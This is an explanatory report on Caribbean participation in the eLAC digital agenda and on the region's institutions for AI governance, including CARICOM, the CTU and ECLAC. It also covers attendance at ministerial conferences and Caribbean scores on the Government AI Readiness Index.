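# Caribbean participation in eLAC and Caribbean approaches to AI governance

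## The Caribbean states and the bodies that coordinate their digital policy

Caribbean governments coordinate their artificial intelligence (AI) policy through two sets of institutions. One is eLAC, the Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, a list of shared objectives that ministers from across both regions renew every two years. The Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), a United Nations body, acts as its secretariat. The other set is specific to the Caribbean and consists mainly of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of fifteen members, and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental organisation that develops common policy on information and communications technology (ICT).

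Most of the countries concerned are small. In *Member States and Associate Members*, CARICOM classes all its countries as developing and lists the lack of economies of scale among their shared problems. A ministry with few specialists can split the work of writing AI rules with its neighbours, and suppliers are more likely to listen to a group of governments than to one alone. However, none of the bodies described here can change a member state's law on its own.

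### Which states count as Caribbean

Sixteen sovereign states usually count as Caribbean in this field: fourteen of CARICOM's members, plus Cuba and the Dominican Republic. The region also includes British, Dutch, French and US territories with varying degrees of self-government. No organisation has all of these states and territories as full members, so "the Caribbean" can mean different groups in different documents.

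Barbados, Guyana, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago founded CARICOM in 1973. According to the joining dates in Guyana Times' *CARICOM Member States and Associate Members*, eight more members followed within a year, then the Bahamas in 1983, Suriname in 1995 and Haiti in 2002. Montserrat is a full member although it is a British overseas territory, not a sovereign state. globalEDGE, a business reference site at Michigan State University, lists five associate members, all British territories: Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the Turks and Caicos Islands, Anguilla and the British Virgin Islands. Writeups24's news item *CARICOM welcomes Curacao as new associate member* adds Curaçao, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands that older lists still show as an observer. The Dominican Republic is an observer, and Cuba has no membership of any kind.

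The CTU's membership overlaps with CARICOM's but does not match it. In its membership prospectus, CTU (2024) listed eighteen member states: every CARICOM member except Haiti, plus Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Cuba and Sint Maarten, a Dutch territory, are associate state members, which can take part in all activities and chair committees but cannot vote. Presentations such as CTU's *The Caribbean Telecommunications Union* give a total of twenty member states because they include these two. The CTU's rules also allow Haiti and Bermuda to join as full members and the Dominican Republic as an associate, but none of them was listed. Curaçao was not listed as a state member either, but its telecommunications regulator belonged alongside the private-sector and civil-society members. The three most populous countries in the Caribbean,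 Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Cuba, therefore have no vote in the organisation that drafts the region's common digital policy.

ECLAC has a much wider membership of 45 states, some of them outside the region, according to Dominguez's *Panamá obtiene presidencia pro témpore de la CEPAL en 2028-2030* (2026), written for Panama's foreign ministry. All sixteen sovereign Caribbean states belong, as do the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, whose Caribbean territories, including Montserrat, are associate members without a vote. The Dominican Republic, which is not a member of CARICOM, chairs ECLAC until 2028, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *República Dominicana asume presidencia de la Cepal hasta 2028* (2026).

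The last grouping, small island developing states (SIDS), is a UN category with no decision-making power. It covers small countries, mostly islands, that are exposed to natural disasters and to economic shocks from abroad, and UN agencies use it to direct research and aid. It includes Belize, Guyana and Suriname, although they are on the mainland. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also marks Cuba and the Dominican Republic as SIDS in its membership list.

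| State or territory | CARICOM | CTU | ECLAC | SIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas, Jamaica, Belize, Guyana, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados, Grenada, St Vincent and the Grenadines, St Lucia, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, St Kitts and Nevis | Member | Member | Member | Yes |
| Haiti | Member | Not listed | Member | Yes |
| Montserrat | Member | Member | Associate | Yes, as a territory |
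| Anguilla, British Virgin Islands, Cayman Islands, Turks and Caicos Islands | Associate | Member | Associate | Yes, as territories |
| Bermuda | Associate | Not listed | Associate | Yes, as a territory |
| Cuba | None | Associate, no vote | Member | Yes |
| Dominican Republic | Observer | Not listed | Member | Yes |
| Curaçao | Associate | Regulator only | Associate | Yes, as a territory |
| Sint Maarten | Observer | Associate, no vote | Associate | Yes, as a territory |
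| Aruba | Observer | Not listed | Associate | Yes, as a territory |

### What each body can decide

ECLAC's members meet in full session every two years. At the October 2026 session, they passed resolutions, set the commission's work priorities and extended its cooperation mechanisms (Presidencia de la República Dominicana, *Cepal concluye su 41.º período de sesiones en República Dominicana*, 2026). Such resolutions instruct the ECLAC secretariat and make recommendations to governments, but do not legally require members to change their own laws. Staff at the secretariat's subregional headquarters in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, do research, advise Caribbean governments and bring them into ECLAC's meetings, but do not make decisions for them.

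CARICOM has the strongest formal powers. Under the 2001 Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas, which now governs the bloc, decisions of the Conference of Heads of Government bind the members and normally require every member's agreement. Councils of ministers can also bind members, ordinarily with the votes of three quarters of them, which means twelve of the fifteen. But a decision creates rights and obligations for people and companies in a country only after that country has completed its own constitutional procedures, which often means passing an act of parliament. The Caribbean Court of Justice can hear disputes about the treaty, though only for states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

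The CTU has a treaty of its own, which Caribbean heads of government concluded on 28 April 1989. Four organs share its work:

- The Technical Conference brings together senior officials, companies and civil society, and formulates policy.
- The Executive Council, made up of permanent secretaries and technical officers from the ICT ministries, sends approved recommendations upward.
- The General Conference of Ministers sets the general direction. Each member state has one vote.
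- The Secretariat carries out the work programme.

Members undertake to comply with the General Conference's decisions, according to the CTU's prospectus, and to pay an annual contribution, which ranges from about US$7,800 to US$68,900 for states. The prospectus sets no penalty for failing to comply with the decisions and provides no tribunal to rule on a breach.

The CTU's past work suggests that such a duty can produce common frameworks, which states then act on at their own speed. In 2008 it finished the first phase of a project that gave the Caribbean a harmonised framework for managing radio spectrum, and in 2016 a second phase dealt with frequency allocation, cross-border interference and pricing. In 2024 the CTU still described the resulting plan as "now being implemented". It could also cite twelve internet exchange points, the local facilities where networks exchange traffic.

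### How eLAC works

eLAC has four levels, which ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024) sets out.

The Ministerial Conference is eLAC's highest body, where ministers and senior officials adopt the next agenda and judge progress on the last one. It is part of ECLAC and not independent of it. When ministers agreed in Santiago in November 2024 to add "digital transformation" to the Conference's name, they had the secretariat submit the agreement to ECLAC's Committee of the Whole, which was to meet in New York in 2025.

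Between conferences, a smaller group called the Presiding Officers supervises activities, approves new working groups, draws up the work programme and represents eLAC in other forums. The rules provide for eight representatives, two each from the Andean countries, Central America and Mexico, the Southern Cone, and the Caribbean. ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) lists only seven countries elected at the Santiago conference. Chile took the chair, and the six vice-chairs were Trinidad and Tobago, the Dominican Republic, Brazil, Uruguay, Peru and Colombia. The report does not give their subregions. The Dominican Republic and Trinidad and Tobago appear to have filled the Caribbean's two seats, in which case Trinidad and Tobago was the only representative for CARICOM's fifteen members.

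Each government also names a national focal point, an institution or person that organises the country's participation. The focal point must find the means to send someone to the preparatory meetings and the Conference, so the government bears the cost of taking part. Working groups do the detailed work, each with a specific task and a coordinating country, and governments choose who joins. One of these groups is the Working Group for the Caribbean. The Presiding Officers can admit companies, international organisations and civil-society groups as observers.

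ECLAC serves as technical secretariat, preparing the meetings, writing studies and compiling indicators. It also runs a Digital Development Observatory, which collects comparable statistics, and a policy laboratory, where officials design and test new measures. *eLAC*, an ECLAC briefing note from March 2026, also lists a training school for public officials, with an edition planned for Jamaica that year.

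The ministers adopt a set of objectives, not a treaty. In the Santiago Declaration they "resolve to" adopt the agenda and to continue strengthening cooperation under it. There is no ratification clause, date of entry into force or penalty. The objectives open with verbs such as "support", "foster" and "encourage", and each government chooses how to pursue them. The numerical targets do not commit any particular country either. One was for 30 countries to have a national cybersecurity strategy by 2026, up from 17 of 33 in 2023, and another was to double the share of the population covered by 5G networks. ECLAC set these as regional benchmarks, so the region could meet them even if a particular government did nothing.

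This light arrangement lets governments revise the text every two years without reopening a treaty and add subjects quickly. *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda* (Alexander, 2023), a set of slides from the Port of Spain headquarters, showed a draft of eLAC2026 with 35 objectives; ministers adopted 38. On 2 December 2026 they replaced that agenda with eLAC2028, which has 36 objectives and includes artificial intelligence in its title, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026).

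### The CARICOM Single ICT Space

On 16 February 2017, at a meeting in Georgetown, Guyana, CARICOM's heads of government approved a roadmap for a CARICOM Single ICT Space. The idea extends the Caribbean Single Market and Economy, CARICOM's project for the free movement of goods, services, capital and skilled workers, into digital matters. Cassimire (2024), in *Advancing the Adoption of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a presentation by the CTU's deputy secretary-general, quotes the official definition, "an ICT-enabled borderless space" for economic, social and cultural integration, and gives its main components:

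- harmonised policy, law and regulation on ICT
- robust national and regional broadband networks
- common frameworks for governments, service providers and consumers
- secure technology and management systems

The roadmap came before most governments had any AI policy to harmonise, so its relevance to AI is inferred. The heads of government wanted ICT policy, law and regulation to match across the Community. AI is a form of ICT, so if each member writes its own AI rules, the differences that the Single ICT Space is supposed to remove will reappear. Cassimire wrote "Hence an AI policy harmonisation thrust!" at the end of the list of components, drawing the same conclusion.

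The inference was useful to the CTU because harmonising ICT policy was already its job, so it could start on AI without a new treaty or mandate from the heads of government. Its Caribbean AI Task Force later took up the work and published a final report in July 2026. The roadmap gives the CTU a reason to draft common AI rules but no power to impose them. Differences in membership are again a problem. Haiti belongs to CARICOM but was not on the CTU's list of members, and both Haiti and the Bahamas are outside the single market that the Single ICT Space is meant to extend. Four British territories can vote in the CTU but not among CARICOM's heads of government.

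### One proposal by each route

Suppose a Caribbean government wants a common rule on how ministries buy AI systems. The rule would require the supplier to disclose how it tested the system before a ministry signs a contract, and the contract would have to let the government recover its data and change suppliers. Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, told reporters at the December 2026 conference that digital sovereignty includes the capacity to make informed technology purchases and avoid dependence on AI suppliers, 24 Horas reports.

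Through eLAC, the government's focal point would bring the proposal to a preparatory meeting, and ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean would have to accept it. eLAC2026 already had related objectives. Objective 10 called for guidelines and regulations on AI, and objective 21 for regulatory convergence in digital trade. Objective 33 covered moving public procurement online but did not address the purchase of AI. Since ministers have just adopted eLAC2028, a new objective would probably have to wait for the next conference. A working group would be quicker. The Presiding Officers would approve it or give the task to the Caribbean group, and the group could draw on the policy laboratory's practical guides to public-sector AI projects. The result would be a voluntary model clause that nobody would enforce, though the Observatory could count how many countries had adopted it.

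Through the CTU, officials and companies would work on a text in the Technical Conference, the Executive Council would approve it as a recommendation, and the ICT ministers of eighteen states and territories would decide whether to adopt it. Cuba and Sint Maarten could join the debate but not vote. If the ministers adopted the text, members would have a duty to comply. However, finance ministries and procurement agencies usually control government purchasing, so each ICT minister would have to persuade a colleague at home. The CTU would not sanction a country where that failed.

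CARICOM could adopt the rule by a vote of twelve of its fifteen member governments in a council of ministers, or by a unanimous decision of its heads of government. The rule would then bind every full member, including Haiti and Montserrat, but not Cuba, the Dominican Republic or CARICOM's associate members, four of which vote in the CTU. Each member would still have to write the rule into its own procurement law or regulations, which national auditors and courts would enforce day to day. In principle, another member could take a government that failed to act to the Caribbean Court of Justice.

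The CTU can also draft a policy text and pass it to CARICOM's ministers or heads of government for a decision. Specialists then do the technical work, and people who can commit a whole government make the decision. This sequence also adds a second round of agreement, among a slightly different set of members, before any national parliament or procurement agency sees the text.

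## Caribbean states in eLAC, from 2005 to eLAC2028

Ministers adopted the first eLAC plan, eLAC2007, in Rio de Janeiro in 2005. The plan covered the Caribbean as well as Latin America, but Latin American governments have done most of the organising since then. *The eLAC Action Plan for the Caribbean*, a slide presentation by Herakleous, an ECLAC economic affairs officer, traces the later agendas through Lima, Montevideo, Mexico City, Cartagena and Santiago. None of the ten ministerial conferences up to and including São Paulo in December 2026 has been held in a Caribbean state.

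### Caribbean priorities in 2015

In June 2015, ten years into the eLAC process, ECLAC's office in Port of Spain published *Working paper on the eLAC 2018 Digital Agenda* (Williams, 2015). The paper called the draft of eLAC2018 a solid foundation but said it needed more input from the English-speaking Caribbean. The draft came from a preparatory meeting in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2014, and ministers were due to ratify it in Mexico City in August 2015. Caribbean delegates therefore had about two months to propose amendments based on the paper's suggestions.

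Williams went through all 24 objectives and recommended changes to 12. Many of the changes were only a few words long, but they responded to particular Caribbean problems:

- The objective on universal access should say "affordable", and the one on broadband should mention cost. Cable & Wireless had recently bought a competitor, Columbus Communications, and Williams feared that weaker competition would reduce investment and keep prices high.
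- The infrastructure objective should include satellites, which might suit small and remote islands.
- Caribbean countries had each chosen one of three different standards for digital television. Williams wanted them to coordinate early on digital radio so that this would not happen again.
- Banks in some countries could not offer small online businesses a way to take electronic payments, partly because of strict rules against money laundering. The e-commerce objective should therefore cover systems for international settlement.
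- Small islands would need to specialise and sell to their neighbours, so the agenda should encourage regional and subregional markets for ICT services.

The paper also proposed two new objectives. One concerned universal service funds, which collect a small charge on telecommunications services and spend it on extending access. The other would have established shared infrastructure for geographic data. The digital economy objective closest to AI was on big data analytics, and Williams accepted it unchanged.

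Some of these ideas are in eLAC2026. Its first three objectives mention universal access funds, affordable access and satellites. It is hard to tell whether Caribbean delegates put them there, since Latin American countries also have remote areas and expensive broadband. None of the 38 objectives deals with geographic data infrastructure or the international settlement of payments.

Several factors probably limited Caribbean participation in eLAC. Each government pays for its own delegates, and a ministry with few ICT specialists may not be able to spare one for a preparatory meeting in Costa Rica. ECLAC also drafts the agenda in Spanish and translates it into English. CTU members could already work on shared problems through that organization. Williams thought eLAC could be useful for bringing countries outside the CTU into its work on radio spectrum. For example, signals crossing the border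 between Haiti and the Dominican Republic had interrupted radio, television and mobile phone services.

### Who went to Santiago in 2024

The ninth ministerial conference met in Santiago, Chile, on 7 and 8 November 2024. ECLAC's official report lists 22 Latin American and Caribbean countries as participants. Eight of them were Caribbean: six CARICOM members, Cuba and the Dominican Republic. The Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Suriname did not attend. Of the region's 17 other countries, only Argentina, Nicaragua and Venezuela were absent.

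| State | Delegates | Head of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 9 | Director for international organisations, foreign ministry |
| Cuba | 3 | Ambassador to Chile |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 3 | Deputy national chief digital officer |
| Barbados | 2 | Permanent secretary, innovation ministry |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 1 | Telecommunications engineer |
| Grenada | 1 | Chair of the telecommunications regulator |
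| Jamaica | 1 | Executive director of the Broadcasting Commission |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 1 | Director of the telecommunications regulator |

The Dominican Republic sent as many people as the six CARICOM states combined, and Brazil sent eleven. All three Cuban delegates worked at Cuba's embassy in Santiago, but no CARICOM delegate came from an embassy. Four CARICOM states sent one delegate each, who could not have followed a panel and negotiated a text at the same time. Rodney Taylor, the CTU's secretary-general, also attended, in the category for intergovernmental organisations.

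Herakleous reports that 11 Caribbean nations and more than 30 Caribbean participants attended the same conference, but the participant list does not support either number. It has 21 delegates from the eight states, or 22 people including Taylor. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands, which have Caribbean territories, also attended, but they sent embassy and consular staff and nobody from the territories.

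In a press release, ECLAC (2024) said 41 countries took part, 23 of them Latin American or Caribbean, while the official report lists 33 and 22. ECLAC seems to have counted more loosely for the press release. The report's list relies on what participants entered in the conference register, so it may omit some people who attended. Eight is still the better figure for Caribbean states, because the report names those states and their delegates, and even the press release's total would allow for only one more.

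Trinidad and Tobago and the Dominican Republic became vice-chairs, and Caribbean officials spoke on two of the five panels. Cordel Green, of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, and Guido Gómez Mazara, of the Dominican telecommunications regulator, discussed AI and governance. Junior McIntyre, from Trinidad and Tobago's digital ministry, and Julissa Cruz Abreu, also from the Dominican regulator, discussed AI and productivity. No Caribbean government had a speaker on the panels about inclusion, e-government or international cooperation.

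### AI objectives and targets in eLAC2026

Four of the 38 objectives that ministers adopted in Santiago are specifically about AI:

- Objective 10 calls for guidelines and regulations that protect human rights and privacy, make models secure and reduce bias, while leaving room for innovation and for rules to change with the technology.
- Objective 11 covers the use of AI in health, education, environmental protection and important economic sectors, with an emphasis on local solutions.
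- Objective 12 is about investment in AI research, education and training.
- Objective 13 encourages countries to join global, regional and national initiatives, particularly on talent, data, infrastructure and AI strategies.

Neither these objectives nor the other 34 mention small islands, though a small state can still use most of them. Objective 15, on sharing AI models and data through open standards, may be more useful to a country that cannot afford to train a model than to Brazil or Mexico. But the agenda does not address the problems of being small, such as a regulator with few staff or a market too small to attract suppliers.

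Ministers set one numerical target on AI, which was for six countries to rank as "pioneers" in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) by 2026, up from three in 2023. ECLAC and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence publish the index, which scores countries on their conditions for AI, their research and use of it, and their governance. It sorts them into three groups, of which "pioneers" is the highest.

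The 2023 edition of the index, which supplied the baseline, covered twelve countries, none of them Caribbean. The 2024 and 2025 editions covered nineteen, including Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica. Jamaica was the only one of CARICOM's fourteen sovereign members with a score. Because the index did not measure Barbados or Guyana, a new AI law or more trained specialists in either country would not have moved the region closer to the target. The 2025 edition still had only three pioneers: Chile, Brazil and Uruguay.

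The 5G target starts from a baseline of 36% coverage, an average for eight countries, of which only the Dominican Republic is Caribbean. Another target is to raise the share of people with advanced digital skills from 14% to 20%. The 14% baseline covers nine countries, including the Dominican Republic and Jamaica.

### The Working Group for the Caribbean

eLAC's Presiding Officers established the Working Group for the Caribbean on 28 January 2025, at their first meeting after the Santiago conference. Herakleous attributes the decision to the Caribbean's unique characteristics and growing interest in eLAC there. Earlier working groups had specialised in subjects such as connectivity, cybercrime and AI, while this one works on several subjects for Caribbean countries.

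Government focal points can join the group, as can other organisations involved in digital transformation and existing regional initiatives. This allows both the CTU and countries outside the CTU to take part. The group has three sub-groups, which cover AI, digital sovereignty and cybersecurity, and e-governance. The sub-groups can commission studies, hold dialogues, arrange technical assistance and set performance indicators.

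The AI sub-group's first recommendations were to:

- help develop standards and guidelines for the quality of data used in AI
- promote a dialogue on creating a Caribbean large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots
- give technical assistance to countries writing AI strategies
- map each country's work on AI governance and produce a report per country, as part of a regional readiness assessment
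- study the effect of AI on productivity in different sectors
- write a practical guide to AI in the public sector and run a training activity on it

The country reports would probably be the most useful of these to a government deciding what to do next, since they would show which neighbours already had rules it could borrow from. The language model is the most ambitious idea, but the proposal was only to discuss it. Before work could start, governments would have to agree on which Caribbean languages and creoles to include, who would supply the text and who would pay to keep the model up to date.

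The sub-group on digital sovereignty and cybersecurity proposed a study of data embassies, which would suit small islands particularly well. A data embassy is a store of government data that one country keeps in another, under an agreement that the data remain subject to the laws of the country that owns them. A state could recover its land registry or tax records from a data embassy after a hurricane destroyed its servers at home. The sub-group also wanted to build on CARICOM's cybersecurity plans. The e-governance sub-group proposed to assess each country's legal requirements for electronic identity systems.

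Herakleous presented all this as recommendations, without deadlines or budgets, and there is little sign of finished AI products. According to 24 Horas, ECLAC brought five documents to the São Paulo conference in December 2026, on capturing value from AI, AI in companies, progress under eLAC2026, digital skills and high-performance computing. None was a Caribbean study or a set of country reports, and the titles of the papers on companies and computing mention only Latin America. The policy laboratory's practical guides to public-sector AI projects come closest to the sub-group's list, but they serve all eLAC countries.

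Training has gone further. ECLAC planned to hold the 2026 edition of its School on Digital Transformation and Innovation in the Caribbean in Kingston, Jamaica. A course in the region can reach people who would not be chosen as their country's only delegate to a ministerial conference, and it is useful even if governments reach no agreement. However, training does not create new posts in ministries that have only one AI specialist.

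### eLAC2028 and the São Paulo conference

Brazil hosted the tenth ministerial conference in São Paulo and took over the chair from Chile. Twenty-four countries adopted eLAC2028 there on 2 December 2026, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). If all 24 belong to the region, at least seven are Caribbean, because the region has only 17 non-Caribbean countries. At least five of those seven are CARICOM members, since Cuba and the Dominican Republic can account for no more than two. This does not prove that more Caribbean states attended than in 2024.

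The terms of the officers elected in Santiago, including Trinidad and Tobago and the Dominican Republic, ended with the São Paulo conference. The Dominican Republic presides over ECLAC, but that separate office does not give it one of the Caribbean's two seats among the Presiding Officers.

Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026) listed digital sovereignty, AI, connectivity and the transformation of production as subjects for the conference. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) reported that digital sovereignty became the new agenda's regional priority. The agenda's 36 objectives aim to improve the conditions for building AI infrastructure and to respond to the economic and social changes that AI brings. According to La Estrella de Panamá, the broader hope is that the region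 will produce some of the value from technology instead of only consuming it.

According to 24 Horas, Marco Llinás of ECLAC thought Latin America could concentrate on its strengths, such as applications for farming, and did not have to take part in every stage of producing AI. It could also attract data centres with cheap, clean energy. He thought countries should have some control over the data in those centres, buy from several technology suppliers and cooperate on computing networks.

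Most Caribbean islands generate electricity from imported fuel and pay high prices for it, so they are unlikely to compete with Brazil or Chile for large data centres. Buying technology well is a more realistic aim, especially if several small governments negotiate together. A shared computing network could also help Caribbean universities if the larger countries give them affordable access.

### The Santiago and Cartagena AI declarations

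Latin American and Caribbean governments have also negotiated on AI outside eLAC. In October 2023 Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, held a ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in Santiago. The resulting declaration, which six Caribbean states signed, supported an ethical approach based on human rights and began work towards an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. Ministers adopted eLAC2026 in a separate text, the Santiago Declaration of November 2024. In August 2024 Colombia hosted a summit in Cartagena that led to a declaration on AI governance, education and the development of national AI industries. Neither summit's declaration is binding.

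Twenty countries agreed on another regional AI plan, which includes a new group of experts to combat disinformation, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. Objective 29 of eLAC2026 is devoted to disinformation and calls for media education and mechanisms to stop false and illegal content from spreading.

The AI declarations can concentrate on principles for a single technology, while eLAC has to cover AI alongside broadband, digital identity and other digital issues. But eLAC has a permanent secretariat and regular conferences. Each extra process means more meetings and documents for a small state, so a government with one specialist may get more from following eLAC closely than from sending that person to every summit.

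### What small states gain from taking part

eLAC gives Caribbean governments a share of the offices out of proportion to their populations. The Caribbean has less than a tenth of the region's people, but its two reserved seats are a quarter of the Presiding Officers. By number of states it does less well, with 16 of the region's 33. The seats may already have helped. Less than three months after Trinidad and Tobago and the Dominican Republic became vice-chairs, the Presiding Officers created the Caribbean working group. This does not prove that the two countries were responsible, but they were in the room when it happened.

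Few Caribbean ministries could pay for their own comparative study of AI in government, but through eLAC they can get one cheaply from ECLAC without hiring consultants. They can also question officials from Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, whose governments have had more staff and time to work on AI policy.

The critics have a good case about the agenda's content. The AI objectives are general enough for any country to accept, and the targets mostly measure places where ECLAC already has data, which leaves out most of CARICOM. Spanish is the original language of the main texts. Larger countries send more people, host the conferences and have more statistics, so the agenda follows their concerns even without hostility towards small states.

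Low attendance, for which Caribbean governments are partly responsible, makes this worse. Eight Caribbean states missed the conference that adopted eLAC2026. Those that attend could make a modest request for an AI target with a Caribbean baseline, such as the number of CARICOM states for which the working group has completed a governance report. ECLAC could start the count at zero, and ministers would know at the next conference whether any reports had been completed.

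## What Caribbean states can and cannot yet do to govern AI

National governments have to inspect AI systems and fine the companies that sell them, because neither eLAC nor the CTU can, and most Caribbean governments are not yet equipped to do so. According to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026), no CARICOM member has a binding AI law, and as of early 2026 none had a standalone national AI strategy in force. Most have passed a data protection law, but the Task Force lists a commissioner or a working office in only three of them.

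### How the readiness index works

Most comparisons of Caribbean governments use the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights grouped the 2024 edition's 40 indicators into dimensions and the dimensions into three pillars. A country's score on each pillar was the simple average of its scores on that pillar's dimensions, and its total score, out of 100, was the simple average of its three pillar scores.

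The 2023 edition had the same pillars:

- Government covered vision (whether the country has a national AI strategy), governance and ethics, digital capacity, and adaptability.
- Technology sector covered the sector's maturity, its capacity to innovate, and human capital.
- Data and infrastructure covered infrastructure, the availability of data, and how representative the data are.

The Dominican Republic, for example, scored 68.07, 25.34 and 58.73 on the three pillars, for a total of 50.71. Vision was one of four dimensions in the government pillar. If the 2023 edition weighted dimensions equally, as the 2024 edition did, full marks for vision added 25 points to that pillar and just over eight to the total. Publishing one document could therefore have raised Jamaica's total from 41.32 to nearly that of the Dominican Republic.

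Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the method for the 2025 edition. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, with 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

### Caribbean scores in 2023 and 2025

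*Artificial intelligence readiness in the Caribbean* (Alexander, Døhl Diouf and Wooding, 2024), written for ECLAC, analyses the 2023 AI readiness scores of the sixteen sovereign Caribbean states. The Caribbean AI Task Force used the paper's figures to calculate averages of about 51 for data and infrastructure, 33 for government and 28 for the technology sector. Every country except the Dominican Republic scored zero on vision. Weak cybersecurity measures and a lack of ethical principles for AI also lowered the government scores.

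Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 after finding errors in the scores and ranks. The corrected version ranks Jamaica 99th, Trinidad and Tobago 120th and Haiti 190th. The Task Force's July 2026 report still uses the December ranks of 93rd, 122nd and 189th. Its table also lists those 2025 ranks with total scores from 2024 and cites the 2023 index as the source. The table below uses the corrected ranks and includes two of the six pillar scores.

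| State | 2023 rank (of 193) | 2025 rank (of 195) | Policy capacity, 2025 | Governance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 66 | 84 | 61.0 | 55.4 |
| Jamaica | 98 | 99 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 104 | 120 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Bahamas | 93 | 123 | 8.0 | 53.6 |
| Cuba | 123 | 136 | 46.5 | 35.2 |
| St Lucia | 118 | 142 | 4.0 | 34.4 |
| Guyana | 116 | 146 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 105 | 147 | 23.0 | 48.4 |
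| Barbados | 102 | 155 | 15.5 | 40.8 |
| Belize | 129 | 158 | 7.5 | 23.1 |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 130 | 166 | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 106 | 170 | 11.5 | 29.6 |
| Dominica | 127 | 174 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Grenada | 128 | 176 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Suriname | 124 | 181 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Haiti | 184 | 190 | 11.5 | 13.3 |

All sixteen countries ranked lower in 2025 than in 2023. The new method and faster progress elsewhere probably explain much of the fall, since it is unlikely that every government became less capable in two years. Jamaica's rise from 122nd in 2024, which both Oxford Insights and the Task Force present as an achievement, only brought it back to about where it was in 2023.

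Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition of its index as the latest on its website in late October 2026. In August, under the title "An index only measures what it can see", the company had invited governments to submit evidence for the index.

### What the index misses in a small state

In *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, Oxford Insights estimated between 40% and 50% of the data for Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines because no figures were available. On that basis, Antigua and Barbuda and St Kitts and Nevis ranked 105th and 106th, close to Trinidad and Tobago. Two years later, the two countries ranked 147th and 170th. Oxford Insights also corrected the 2023 edition two weeks after publishing it, though the report describes the corrections as minor (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023).

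Alexander and colleagues thought that some of the index's indicators did not suit small countries. One counts a country's machines on a list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, and every Caribbean country scores zero. The University of the West Indies has a supercomputer in Jamaica, but it is too small to count. They also pointed out that the index did not measure the skills of public servants, which matter a great deal in a ministry with one or two specialists.

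The governance scores can also be misleading. In 2025 Barbados scored almost the same as Trinidad and Tobago, although Barbados has a modern data protection law in force and a commissioner. Trinidad and Tobago has brought only part of its law into force and has no functioning regulator.

Similar criticisms apply to AI indexes in general. Chatham House (2023) called readiness an ambiguous concept that researchers can gauge only through inconsistent proxies. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) argued that the indexes reward formal strategies and patents and overlook adaptive governance, which puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a disadvantage. The Oxford Insights ranks are reliable enough to show that most Caribbean governments have little AI policy, but a difference of ten or twenty places between two countries means very little.

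### Staff, infrastructure and missing data

The available skills figures cover the general population, not the officials who would have to assess an AI system or negotiate a contract for one. UNESCO estimates that 19% of people aged 15 and over in Latin America and the Caribbean can use formulas in a spreadsheet and 5% can write a computer program. In Jamaica, only 6% can use spreadsheet formulas. A 2021 survey in Trinidad and Tobago found that 23% of adults could, but the two countries' figures come from different surveys, so the actual gap may be smaller.

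The region has more talent among its young people. In 2022, 21,704 students in 20 countries and territories sat the regional school examination in information technology, and 80% earned a grade good enough for university entry. But few go on to advanced study. ECLAC's *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025) counted about 3,600 students on information technology courses at six Caribbean universities in 2021/22, only 19 of whom were working towards a doctorate.

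Many skilled people also emigrate, but the usual estimates of how many come from International Monetary Fund research published in 2006. The Caribbean AI Task Force treats them as evidence of a lasting problem, not as current rates. The newer Fragile States Index rates countries from 0 to 10 on the loss of skilled people. Alexander and colleagues found that Jamaica had scored above 9 every year since 2021, while all the other Caribbean countries in the index except Cuba had improved since 2017. They also warned that professionals can work remotely for foreign companies without leaving the Caribbean. A regulator could therefore lose its AI specialist even if that person did not emigrate.

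Broadband costs more than 5% of average income in Latin America and the Caribbean, against an international target of 2%. Prices differ widely within the Caribbean. Adjusted for the cost of living, a large mobile package cost 2.8 times the global median in Curaçao but almost exactly the median in Puerto Rico. Caribbean countries generally have good 3G and 4G coverage, but people use less mobile data than elsewhere, probably because of the price. If a government moves a service to an AI chatbot, people who cannot afford data will find it harder to use the service or complain about it.

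The Task Force also cites a 2013 ITU study, according to which 75% to 85% of Latin American and Caribbean internet traffic passed through Miami, including traffic between local users and local websites. That figure combines both regions, and the Caribbean has its own internet exchange points, so the Caribbean share today could be quite different. The route data take matters less for AI governance than where a supplier stores them and what the contract allows the supplier to do with them.

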